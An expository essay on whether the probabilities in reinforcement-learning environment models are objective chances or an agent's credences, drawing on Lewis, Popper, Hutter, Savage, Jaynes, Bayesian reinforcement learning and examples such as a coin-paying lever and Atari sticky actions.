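# Objective and subjective probability in reinforcement-learning environment models

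## What an environment model is, and what its probabilities could mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. After each action, the agent receives some information and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things went. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, so it helps to predict what an action is likely to lead to. An environment model is a function that gives the probability of what the agent will perceive next, for every record of the past and every available action.

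Engineers can build and run such a function without asking what its probabilities mean. If a model gives probability 0.9 to a payout, the 0.9 might be a physical property of the machine that pays. It could also measure somebody's confidence, which raises the question of whose. The mathematics is compatible with both answers. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a survey of his theory of ideal learning agents, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) notes that degrees of belief that follow a few plausible rules obey the same axioms as physical probabilities.

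### Actions, percepts and histories

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, as Hutter defines it, the agent chooses an action by its policy, a rule that may take into account everything that has happened so far. The environment then produces a percept, which may depend on that same past and on the new action. A percept consists of an observation and a reward. In the notation used here, a is an action, e is a percept, and h is the history, the record of all actions and percepts so far.

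The most common formal version is the Markov decision process, which the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses throughout. In this process, the world is always in one of a set of states, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. For any s and a, these probabilities add up to one.

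A machine has one lever and a tray. The tray either holds a coin or is empty, so there are two states, and the only action is to pull the lever. Each pull clears the tray and then drops a coin into it with probability 0.9. The result of one pull doesn't affect the next, so p(coin | empty, pull) = p(coin | coin, pull) = 0.9, and the probability of two payouts in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Now suppose the lever jams for good after three payouts in a row. A coin in the tray might be the first of a streak or the third, so the tray alone no longer determines the probability of the next coin. Adding a counter to the state would solve this case, but in general any detail of the past might matter, so it is safer to let the probability depend on the whole history. The result is the history-based environment, μ(e | h, a), which is the probability of percept e given the history h and the action a.

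Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, construct this function from the probabilities of whole percept sequences given whole action sequences. They impose one constraint. Summing over the last percept must give back the probability of the earlier percepts given the earlier actions alone, so that no action can affect what the agent perceived before it. The one-step probability is then a ratio:

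μ(eₙ | h, aₙ) = μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) / μ(e₁…eₙ₋₁ | a₁…aₙ₋₁)

with h the history through step n−1, and a denominator above zero. For the lever without the jam, the probability of a second payout after a first is 0.81 / 0.9, which is 0.9 again. Markov decision processes are a special case of this definition. One can also go the other way and treat each complete history as a state, but then, as Hutter observes, every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime.

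### Chance, frequency and credence

Much later work on chance and belief starts from the account the philosopher David Lewis gave in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). For Lewis, chance is a probability that belongs to the world, "quite regardless of what anyone may believe about it". It applies to single cases, so a particular tritium atom has some chance of decaying within the year whether or not there are other atoms like it. Chances also change with time. In one of his examples, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00 with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance drops to 26% after some bad turns, climbs to 78% at 11:45, and is 100% from the moment the walker arrives. Similarly, if the lever has a 0.9 chance of paying, it has that chance just before the pull, and afterwards the chance is one or zero.

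The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains why few philosophers are content to identify this with a frequency, the share of pulls that pay. A lever pulled exactly once has a payout frequency of one or zero, however the makers built it. Ten pulls at a chance of 0.9 yield exactly nine coins only about 39% of the time. Some frequentists therefore turn to the limit that the frequency would approach if the pulls went on for ever, but we can only ever have finite records, and these do not constrain the limit. Lewis adds that if every pull has the same chance of paying, there is some chance of any frequency. There is therefore some chance that frequency and chance differ, which would be impossible if they were the same thing.

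The problem is worse for history-based environments. If every complete history occurs at most once, a frequentist can't count repeated trials of the same action after the same history. They have to sort histories into kinds, such as all pulls of this lever or all pulls that follow a payout, and different sortings can give different frequencies. Frequencies are still the main evidence about probabilities, but they are a poor candidate for what μ(e | h, a) means.

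Credence is the degree of belief that a particular subject, with particular information, has in a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic analysis, in which your credence in a claim is 0.9 if you would buy or sell, for 0.9 units of value, a bet that pays one unit if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The analysis has known defects (people bluff, and some refuse to bet), but it shows that credence depends on the subject. A player and a mechanic who has looked inside the machine can hold different credences about the same pull without either having made a mistake.

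*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, a paper on the meaning of chance claims, applies a test for telling chance from credence to two weather forecasters. One puts the probability of rain at 0.9 and the other at 0.8. If each were only reporting a private degree of belief, the numbers would describe two different people and could not conflict. But the forecasters plainly disagree, so they must be talking about something besides their own beliefs. The same test can be applied to two environment models with different probabilities by asking whether at least one must be wrong.

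### The Principal Principle

Chance and credence are different things, but a rational person who knows a chance will let it guide belief. Lewis made this exact in what he called the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, that is, a reasonable set of degrees of belief to start from before any evidence comes in. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A, at some time t, equals x. Let E be any further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at t. Then

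C(A | X E) = x.

Given that the chance of A is x, and no other evidence except admissible evidence, one should believe A to degree x. Someone who is sure that the lever has a 0.9 chance of paying out a coin should be 90% confident of getting one.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "admissible". Evidence is admissible if it is relevant to the outcome only because it is relevant to the chance. Lewis imagines a coin that has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, and a person who is still certain that the chance of heads is 50%. The person may be stubborn, but as long as they remain certain, they should believe in heads on the next toss to degree 50%, because the record is only evidence about the chance. Testimony from a reliable witness who saw the coin land is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome, and it rightly overrides the 50%.

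People are seldom certain of a chance. When they are uncertain, the principle makes their credence an average of the possible chances, weighted by how much they believe in each. In Lewis's example, someone has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, so their credence in heads is 62%. For the lever, suppose the casino has loose machines, which pay with chance 0.95, and tight ones, which pay with chance 0.7. If a player is 80% confident of sitting at a loose machine, their credence that the lever will pay a coin is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9.

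The chance is not 0.9 on either hypothesis, so the player's credence of 0.9 is not a belief that the chance is 0.9. After one payout the player has more reason to think the machine loose, and the credence in a second coin rises to about 0.91. Someone who is certain that the chance is 0.9 has the same credence as the player before the first pull, but stays at 0.9 through any run of coins and blanks.

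### What a probability is and what it is about

People often use "subjective" and "objective" to draw two distinctions at once, which Bacciagaluppi (2019) separates in *Unscrambling Subjective and Epistemic Probabilities*. A probability is subjective if it is somebody's degree of belief and objective if it is something in the world. It is also epistemic if it is about a fact that already holds but that we don't know, or ontic if it is about a matter that the state of the world leaves open.

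Two examples in the notes to *Unscrambling Subjective and Epistemic Probabilities* illustrate the second distinction. Beethoven was probably born on 16 December 1770, but the documents record only his baptism on the 17th. His birth date is already fixed, and "probably" reflects our incomplete knowledge of it. Whether an atom will decay in the next hour is, on the usual understanding of the physics, not yet fixed.

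Bacciagaluppi argues that a degree of belief can concern an open outcome, not just a gap in knowledge, and that a chance can concern a settled but unknown fact, not just an open outcome. For example, a person who doesn't believe in chances can still be 90% confident that an atom will decay, which is a subjective probability about an open outcome. For the second case, suppose that the pull has already happened and a cover hides the tray, so it is settled whether the coin is there. If the mechanism reliably leaves a coin under nine covers in ten and hides the result from everyone, it is at least arguable that the 0.9 reflects the physical set-up and would do so even if no one were around to form a belief.

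A subjective probability need not be a statement about someone's mind. *Objective and Subjective Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (2007) takes up this point after a criticism by the physicist Rüdiger Schack. It concludes that when a physicist has a degree of belief about a particle's spin, the proposition is about the spin. Only the degree belongs to the physicist. Likewise, an agent's credence that the lever will pay is about the lever. So the fact that an environment model describes levers, trays and coins does not show that its probabilities are also part of the environment.

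### One symbol, two readings

In a short remark, Hutter describes two ways to interpret the probabilities in an environment model. He starts with a deterministic environment, a function q that determines every percept given the actions, and then replaces q with a probability distribution μ(q) over many such functions. The environment itself may behave stochastically, as μ describes, or the true environment may be deterministic and "we only have subjective (probabilistic) information" about which function it is. He adds that the two interpretations can be combined.

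On the stochastic reading, nothing inside the lever machine determines the result of the next pull in advance, and 0.9 is the chance of a coin. On the deterministic reading, the machine contains a fixed list of coins and blanks, and 0.9 is our total degree of belief in the lists whose next entry is a coin. The casino with loose and tight machines combines the two, since each machine has real chances and we don't know which machine it is. Hutter states a theorem that an agent that plans with weights over deterministic functions takes the same actions as one that plans with the matching step-by-step probabilities.

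For his own purposes, he stipulates that μ is known and describes the true stochastic behaviour of the environment. Later in the same survey he calls the subjective interpretation the most relevant one in AI. These statements are consistent because the first is about the true environment and the second is about a learner's beliefs. But his remark pairs subjective information with a deterministic world, two things that Bacciagaluppi separates, and doesn't cover degrees of belief about a world that is itself indeterministic. He also doesn't specify who "we" are. The people with partial information could be the theorists who wrote down μ, and the agent might know more or less than they do.

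The work on MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, has the same double usage. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which does not know μ and predicts instead with a universal prior, an average over all computable environments that favours those with short programs. Veness and colleagues give one definition of an environment and say it is "used in two distinct ways". It can describe the true environment, which the agent may not know, or the agent's subjective model of it, which is typically learned and often only approximate. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), their shorter paper from the same year, makes the same distinction in a single sentence. Both papers reserve the phrase "environment model" for the agent's version. In the wider sense, the phrase covers any function of this form, whatever its probabilities represent.

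Veness and colleagues had a good technical reason to use one definition for both the true environment and an agent's mixture of possible environments. They prove that if an agent is unsure which of several environments it is in and averages them by prior weight, the resulting mixture also satisfies the definition of an environment. A planning algorithm can therefore take the mixture as input just as it would the true environment. But a reader can't tell from the function alone whether it is the true environment or a mixture.

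Recent papers keep the convention. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves μ for the true environment and uses ν as a general symbol that can also stand for the agent's belief distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes ν(e | h, a) as the probability that the environment will produce e next, which could mean either an objective chance or a credence.

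So the 0.9 in an environment model could be one of three things. It may be a chance, meaning a fact about how the lever behaves that would hold even if nobody had modelled it. It may be the agent's credence, given what the agent has seen. Or it may be the credence of someone other than the agent, such as the designer who wrote the model or an observer who uses it to predict what will happen to the agent.

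## The view that transition probabilities are objective chances

Most writing on reinforcement learning treats transition probabilities as facts about the environment. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto write that the function p "defines the dynamics" of a decision process and that its probabilities "completely characterize the environment's dynamics". In one of their examples, a battery-powered robot collects empty cans. If the robot starts a search with the battery high, the battery is still high afterwards with probability α and low otherwise. It is natural to read α as a fact about the battery, the motors and the building.

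Ordinary practice in the field supports this reading. *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a learning agent that starts out knowing the possible states and actions but not the dynamics. The agent has to estimate the dynamics, most simply by counting. If 700 of 1,000 searches leave the battery high, the estimate of α is 0.7. That estimate may be wrong, and another thousand searches will probably improve it. So α can't be the agent's present degree of belief, because then the agent would be right about α whatever it believed.

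The way performance is measured also supports this view. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) measures a policy by its expected reward under the environment's own probabilities, with later rewards counting for less, and the best policy is the one that maximizes this expectation. An agent with a bad model can act sensibly given that model and still fall short of the best policy (researchers call the shortfall regret). Sutton and Barto also put the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, "not of its knowledge". The workings of a Rubik's cube, for example, are part of the environment even if we know exactly how it works.

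All this rules out the agent's current credence as the meaning of p, but it doesn't establish that p is an objective chance. The agent could be estimating a long-run frequency, or a number that a designer typed into a simulator. To show that p is a chance, a defender of this view has to say what feature of the world p refers to.

### Propensities and actions

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper gave up the frequency view of probability and proposed that probabilities are propensities. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, describes them as tendencies of an experimental arrangement to produce certain outcomes. In the lever example, the arrangement is the machine in its present state together with a pull, and its tendency to produce a coin has strength 0.9. The tendency exists even if somebody pulls the lever once and then scraps the machine.

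Propensities suit probabilities that depend on an action. Conditional probability is usually defined as a ratio, so the probability of a coin given a pull is the probability of a pull and a coin divided by the probability of a pull. But an environment model doesn't include the probability of a pull, which depends on the policy. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* describes a similar case, in which a shopper wonders about the chance of food poisoning from oysters given that it is January. The shopper need not think there is any such thing as the chance of its being January. Likewise, if p(s′ | s, a) is a propensity, it requires only the arrangement that the action would set up, not a probability of the action.

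According to the same paper, propensities can't explain every conditional chance. A wet lawn makes it likely that it rained yesterday, but the lawn has no tendency to produce yesterday's rain. This objection doesn't seem to apply to environment models, because they give the probability of what comes next after a state and an action.

### A lever with no chances in it

Suppose a programmer simulates the lever machine. The program uses a pseudorandom generator, a fixed rule that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence of random-looking numbers between 0 and 1. The program drops a coin whenever the next number is below 0.9. The manual gives the transition probability as 0.9, and any agent that counts coins will estimate it at about 0.9. But anyone who has the code and the seed can list every coin and blank in advance.

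Many philosophers would conclude that the simulated lever's only chances are zero and one. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, quotes Popper's statement that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism", and David Lewis's reply to the question of how to reconcile the two, "it can't be done". The most developed argument is Jonathan Schaffer's, which Glynn also sets out. Applied to the lever, it starts by supposing that the chance of a coin on the next pull is 0.9. Under the Principal Principle, information about the past and the laws is admissible, and here that includes the seed, the code and the number of pulls so far. Together these determine whether the next pull gives a coin, so a reasonable person who knew them would have credence one or zero in a coin. The principle requires this credence to equal the chance, so the chance must be one or zero rather than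 0.9.

Schaffer also argues that if a blank has some chance of occurring, there should be a possible world with the same past and laws in which it occurs, and a deterministic system allows no such world. Schaffer adds that chances should follow from the laws, and that deterministic laws yield only chances of zero or one.

Perhaps the chance event happened earlier, when the program got its seed. Programs often take the seed from the system clock, as the game emulator in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) does to set the initial contents of its memory. If the clock reading was chancy, then before the program started there was a chance of a coin on the tenth pull. Once the program had its seed, that chance was one or zero, just as the chance of Lewis's walker reaching the centre of the labyrinth is one after the walker has arrived.

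This case arises in practice, since researchers train and test many agents in simulators. One of the best-known benchmarks of the 2010s, the Arcade Learning Environment, let agents play games for the Atari 2600 console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the console had no source of randomness and that in almost all games the emulator was deterministic too. In those games, play always began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An algorithm called the Brute exploited this by keeping a tree of all the histories it had been through and replaying the best one so far, with an occasional random action to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

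The 2017 paper's remedy was "sticky actions". At every time step, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in the game Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. The scores of DQN, a neural-network agent that responds to what is on the screen, hardly changed, going from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. The software framework *Dopamine* (2018) made sticky actions its default.

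In an ordinary implementation, a pseudorandom generator decides when an action sticks. The benchmark is then still deterministic once the seed is fixed, and the 0.25 is no more an objective chance than the simulated lever's 0.9. The Brute failed because the repeats differed from game to game and it couldn't foresee them. An older remedy was to begin each game with a random number of idle actions, but the game stayed deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still did well. The scores therefore depend on how much of the determinism an agent can exploit. A believer in objective chance can take this as a sign of real randomness at the level at which the agent plays, while a sceptic will say that the agent doesn't know the seed.

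### Chance at a level of description

Glynn replies to Schaffer that chance is relative to a level of description. The probabilistic laws of genetics could hold even if physics were deterministic. If a breeder crosses two pea plants that each carry both versions of the genes for shape and colour, Mendel's laws give a chance of 0.25 that the offspring will have matching copies for both traits. Biologists use that number to predict and explain, and Glynn argues that it meets all our requirements for a chance. The exact state of every particle may determine the outcome, but it isn't part of the biological description.

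List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, give a precise model of how this could work. Their example system has a state s between 0 and 1. At each step, s becomes 2s if it is at most ½, and 2 − 2s if it is larger. A coarser description records only A for the lower half and B for the upper half. Starting from 1/7, the system moves to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 and back to 2/7, and the coarse record is A, A, B, B, A. The rule is deterministic, but any sequence of As and Bs can occur, so either letter can follow any record. The starting numbers that produce a given record of length t fill an interval of length 1/2ᵗ, which is also the probability of a given sequence of t tosses of a fair coin. List and Pivato conclude that there can be real chances of ½ at the level of As and Bs. In their view, objecting that the exact value of s determines the next letter mixes two levels of description.

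They offer a test to avoid counting every case of ignorance as chance. A probability is purely epistemic if it becomes zero or one when we add complete information about the past, described at the relevant level. Someone halfway through a recording of an old football match may give their team a 2/3 probability of winning. A full record of past matches would settle that result, but not the result of tomorrow's match.

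The simulated lever does badly on this test. If the level of description contains only pulls, coins and blanks, and the seed has 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion seeds and at most that many sequences of coins and blanks. Every pull rules out some of the seeds, and with a good generator a hundred or so pulls would usually leave just one. From then on the record has a single possible continuation, and the 0.9 is purely epistemic even at the agent's own level. This holds even if no real agent could do the calculation, because chance was supposed not to depend on agents. A longer seed only delays the point at which one seed is left. List and Pivato's system avoids the problem because its starting number can have infinitely many digits, which no computer can store. A mechanical lever, whose physical state varies continuously, is a better candidate for chance than its simulation.

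In a note, List and Pivato accept that the sequences of As and Bs are compatible with many other assignments of chances, and that ½ only has some claim to be the most natural because of the symmetry between the letters. So a coarse description can allow for chance without determining how large the chance is.

### Can the dynamics supply the number?

The method of arbitrary functions, which dates to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré in the late nineteenth century, seems to do better. Its standard example is a roulette wheel. In the lever version, each pull spins a wheel inside the machine, and the speed of the spin determines where the wheel stops. A slightly faster spin takes it to the next wedge, and one wedge in ten is a blank. The possible speeds therefore divide into many narrow bands, and nine-tenths of each band yields a coin. If a probability distribution over speeds hardly changes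 across any single band, about nine-tenths of the probability in each band falls on speeds that yield a coin, so the total probability of a coin is about 0.9. Strong and weak players will therefore all see coins about 90% of the time.

Several philosophers have taken this to show that the physics of a device can make its probabilities objective. De Canson (2020) reviews and rejects their claims in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*. The theorem requires a probability distribution over speeds, but it doesn't determine what that distribution means. If the distribution represents somebody's credences about the speed, the resulting 0.9 is also a credence, and if it represents frequencies, the 0.9 is a frequency.

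Wayne Myrvold, one of the philosophers de Canson discusses, holds that the dynamics lead all reasonable credences to the same value, which makes that value the correct one. De Canson replies that the constraint on credences comes from consistency and is not specific to dynamics. If balls 1, 3 and 5 are the white balls in an urn, and someone gives probability 0.1 to drawing each of them, they should give 0.3 to drawing a white ball, although no dynamics are involved. She also denies that stability under changes of input amounts to objectivity, since the properties of a chaotic system are objective even though they depend very sensitively on where it starts.

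De Canson seems right that the theorem can't produce chances from a world that has none. But it does explain why the probability stays the same when a different player pulls the lever, which a defender of objective chances needs to explain. In many environments, though, the probability changes with the player.

### When the state leaves something out

Take two states, s₁ and s₂, and an action, "go". From s₁ the action always leads to the goal, and from s₂ it never does. Suppose the agent's sensors can't tell the two apart, or the designer wants a smaller model, so that the model merges them into one state, m. If w is the share of visits to m on which the agent is really in s₁, then

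p(goal | m, go) = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w.

The agent reaches m through one of two doors, the left leading to s₁ and the right to s₂. The transition probability is 0.8 under a policy that takes the left door 80% of the time and 0.3 under one that takes it 30% of the time, although the doors, the states and the goal are the same. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the result of an action in the merged state depends on the previous action, so no decision process over the merged states can reproduce the original faithfully.

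Hutter gives the general form. The transition probability of a merged state is an average over all the histories that the model lumps together:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ P(s′ | h, a) B(h | s, a),

where P is the environment's probability given the full history h, and B is the weight of that history within the merged state. (This leaves out the reward, which Hutter includes.) When an agent learns from experience, its own policy helps to determine B, because the policy affects which histories come up. Hutter proves that, under weak conditions, the observed frequencies converge to the p with these weights. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) warns that successive samples from a merged state may not be independent, but Hutter's result doesn't require independence. So two agents in the same environment can count carefully for ever and arrive at 0.8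 and 0.3, and neither has made a mistake. The fact that agents can estimate a transition probability from frequencies therefore doesn't show that it belongs to the environment alone.

Modellers who don't wait for an agent's experience have to choose the weights. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) allows any weights that form a probability distribution. *The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) bases them on the stationary distribution, roughly the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares a weighted average with two alternatives: an interval from the lowest to the highest probability among the merged states, and a game in which an opponent picks the underlying state. For m, equal weights give 0.5, the interval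 is from 0 to 1, and an opponent who wants to keep the agent from the goal picks s₂. Only the interval follows from the environment without any assumption about weights or policies, but an interval from 0 to 1 doesn't help with prediction.

Whether the 0.8 is still an objective chance depends largely on whether the description of the past includes the agent's own actions. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* proposes that a real chance must not change when one takes account of further truths about the past. If the past includes which door the agent took, the 0.8 fails this condition, since it rises to one once we learn that the agent went left. By List and Pivato's test it is then purely epistemic. If the past includes only the sequence of merged states, the 0.8 may meet the condition.

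Merging states is also a problem for the propensity reading. The weight w is the probability that the agent went left, given that it is now in m, but m has no tendency to produce an earlier choice of door, just as a wet lawn has no tendency to produce yesterday's rain. The propensity reading of p(s′ | s, a) also did not need a chance for the agent's action, whereas a model that merges states needs probabilities for the agent's earlier actions.

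Sutton and Barto would say that m is not a proper state. They treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Hutter requires the next-step probabilities to be the same for all histories within a state, so neither the weights nor the policy makes a difference. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead requires the weights to depend only on the current merged state, and not on earlier merged states or earlier actions. Different policies can still have different weights, and a single set of weights for all policies is a special case.

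One can consistently insist on proper states, but few models would meet that requirement. Even the model of the can-collecting robot may not meet it when applied to a real machine, because "high" covers a range of charges. A robot that waits with its electronics running will begin its search with less charge than one that sets off straight from the dock, so the frequency it would record for α depends on what it did before searching.

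Hutter's main result shows that an agent can plan well with a model whose transition probabilities are not objective chances. Suppose that, for every action, all the histories merged into one state have the same value under the best policy to within ε. Then an agent can take any weights, compute p from them, and find a policy whose value is within 2ε/(1 − γ)² of the best, where γ is the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Since this bound holds for made-up weights as well as true ones, good results are not evidence that the transition probabilities are chances.

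A defender can still make a relative claim: given a way of describing states and a policy, the probability of reaching the goal from m is 0.8, whatever anyone believes. If two observers of the same agent use the same description and put the probability at 0.8 and 0.6, at least one of them is wrong. The claim doesn't need to specify a policy when the state includes everything relevant. It also holds approximately without one when no policy can control which of the merged possibilities occurs, just as no player can aim for the winning speeds of a finely divided wheel. Otherwise the environment has no single transition function, and a planner comparing policies can't use the same number for all of them. If the past already settles which door the agent took, the 0.8 also doesn't qualify as a chance in Lewis's sense and may be only a frequency, though still an objective one.

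## The view that they are the agent's own credences

An agent can act only on what it has reason to expect. Suppose a player may buy a single pull for 0.92 coins, and the machine is loose, so it pays one coin with chance 0.95. At that chance, the pull is worth buying. But the player can't rule out that the machine is tight, has a credence of only 0.9 that the pull will pay, and sensibly declines. If a mechanic then tells the player that the machine is loose, the player should buy the pull, although nothing about the machine has changed.

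On this view, p(s′ | s, a) is the agent's credence that s′ will follow if it takes action a in state s. A planning agent needs credences even when it knows the chances. Under the Principal Principle, an agent that knows the chance of an outcome should believe to that same degree that the outcome will occur, so the chance affects its decision only through that credence.

This view easily explains two cases that are hard to explain with objective chances. The simulated lever is deterministic, but an agent that doesn't know the seed can still be 90% confident of a coin. In the merged state m, the 0.8 is the credence of an agent that goes left 80% of the time and has forgotten which door it took.

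### Credences from preferences

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive credences from preferences without assuming any chances. His framework, as described in *Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015), has a set of states and a set of consequences, such as winning a prize. Each state is a complete way the world might be, not a state of a decision process. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent has preferences between acts.

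Savage's axioms restrict these preferences. The agent must be able to rank any two acts, and if it prefers f to g and g to h, it must prefer f to h. Another axiom covers acts whose outcomes differ only if some event happens. For example, suppose two bets on the lever pay different prizes if a coin drops and the same prize if it doesn't. The agent's preference between the bets must not depend on what the shared prize is. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) explains that Savage used an informal idea, which he called the sure-thing principle, to motivate both this axiom and another that requires the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state.

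We can get a number from this by offering the agent a choice between a prize if the lever pays a coin and the same prize if a roulette ball lands in certain pockets. If the agent prefers to bet on the lever, it treats a coin as more likely than the ball landing in those pockets. The wheel has 1,000 pockets, and the agent doesn't care which single pocket it bets on. If it prefers the lever to a bet on 899 pockets, but prefers a bet on 901 pockets to the lever, its credence in a coin is between 0.899 and 0.901. We assume only that the agent is indifferent between the pockets, not that they have equal chances. A further axiom ensures that the states can be divided finely enough to make such comparisons as exact as we like.

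The encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* gives the resulting theorem for finitely many consequences. An agent's preferences meet the axioms exactly when there are a probability and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the theorem to two older results. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from bets but took the value of money as given, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles whose probabilities were given. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

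One way to apply this to an environment model is to let each of Savage's states be one of Hutter's deterministic functions q. A policy is then an act, because it leads to a definite series of rewards under each q. The agent's preferences fix its credences about q, and Hutter's theorem converts these into step-by-step probabilities under which the same actions are best. An agent that meets the axioms can therefore have a complete environment model even if nothing in the world happens by chance. Savage's theorem shows only that the agent's probabilities don't require chances, so chances may still exist.

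### Jaynes's charge of projection

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought it was a mistake to treat probabilities as properties of the world. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) called this the Mind Projection Fallacy and compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a small strip of film look like real objects moving across a screen. In his view, a frequency is a property of the world that we can measure, but a probability represents somebody's state of knowledge.

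Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, distinguished two forms of the fallacy. In the first, people mistake what they imagine for a real property of nature, and in the second, they mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. Someone commits the second if they conclude that nothing determines the lever's result because they can't predict it. Jaynes argued that no experiment could show that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one. If a deterministic program like the simulated lever's produced the data, an experimenter who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it just by collecting more data.

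Jaynes's example of sugar in water shows how the credence view can help with a calculation. Water molecules are as likely to knock a sugar molecule left as right, so the best forecast of its future position is its present one. The same reasoning applied backwards suggests it was in the same place a moment ago, so its estimated velocity is zero and sugar should never spread. But if we know there is more sugar on the left, the molecule probably came from there. Jaynes put this information into Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and recovered Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion. He blamed the puzzle on the belief that probabilities are physical, which makes it seem wrong to change one just because our knowledge has changed.

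A believer in chance can do this calculation too, since the density of sugar is a frequency and nobody denies that we can be uncertain about the past. Jaynes is right that failing to find a cause doesn't show that there is none, but it doesn't show that there is a hidden one either. His argument is a good reason not to infer chance from ignorance, but it doesn't rule chance out.

Probabilities can be in the mind without being a matter of choice. *Probability is Subjectively Objective* points out that deciding to be 90% confident of winning a lottery does not improve anyone's odds. The essay also recommends Jaynes's habit of always writing P(A | I), where I is the background information, instead of P(A). Under that rule, an environment model should be written p(e | h, a, I), because agents with the same history can have different background information.

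### Counting as a form of belief

Some agents store their credences in an identifiable place in memory. The standard example is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, described in Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues' survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The agent observes its current state and knows the rewards, but not the transition function. Each pair of state and action has an unknown list θ of probabilities, one for each possible successor state.

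The agent begins with a prior distribution over all such lists. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ₁^(φ₁−1) × θ₂^(φ₂−1) × … × θₙ^(φₙ−1).

The numbers φ behave like counts. When the agent moves to successor i, Bayes' theorem yields another Dirichlet distribution in which φᵢ is larger by one and the other counts are unchanged. To keep track of its distribution, the agent therefore needs to store only the counts, which *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes as a memory of past experiences.

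The next step is to make the counts part of the state. A "hyper-state" (s, φ) consists of the physical state s and all the counts φ. From there, action a leads to s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, φ, a) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″),

where the sum runs over all successors s″, and the count for the observed move then goes up by one. The ratio is the posterior mean of θ, the average of the possible values weighted by the agent's current belief in each. The transition function between hyper-states is completely known, so planning with an unknown model has become planning in a larger process with a known one. In practice the number of hyper-states is usually far too large for an exact solution.

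For example, an action might have two possible successors, each with a prior count of 1. This prior treats every value of θ₁ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) calls it a common choice when there is no prior knowledge. The agent tries the action four times, moving to the first successor three times and to the second once. The counts are now 4 and 2, so the next-step probability of the first successor is 4/6, or about 0.67. That probability rises to 5/7 if the next move is to the first successor and falls to 4/7 if it is to the second.

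This 4/6 differs from the observed frequency of 3/4. An agent with prior counts of 10 each would have a credence of 13/24, or about 0.54, after the same four moves. The textbook chapter *Model-Based Methods* gives an example in which an agent takes an action five times, reaches the third of three states four times, stays in the first once, and never reaches the second. The observed frequency of the second state is zero, but with prior counts of 1 each, the agent's credence in it is 1/8. The agent also has a credence before the first trial, when there is not yet an observed frequency.

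However, the unknown θ still looks like a chance. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the Dirichlet variable as the agent's belief about the transition probability, which suggests that this probability exists apart from the belief. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) explains how de Finetti, whose motto was "Probability does not exist", did without such an objective probability. His approach begins with a symmetry called exchangeability, which means that the agent's credence in a series of outcomes doesn't depend on their order. The counting rule has this property. The probability of three moves to the first successor and then one to the second is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If the move to the second comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20.

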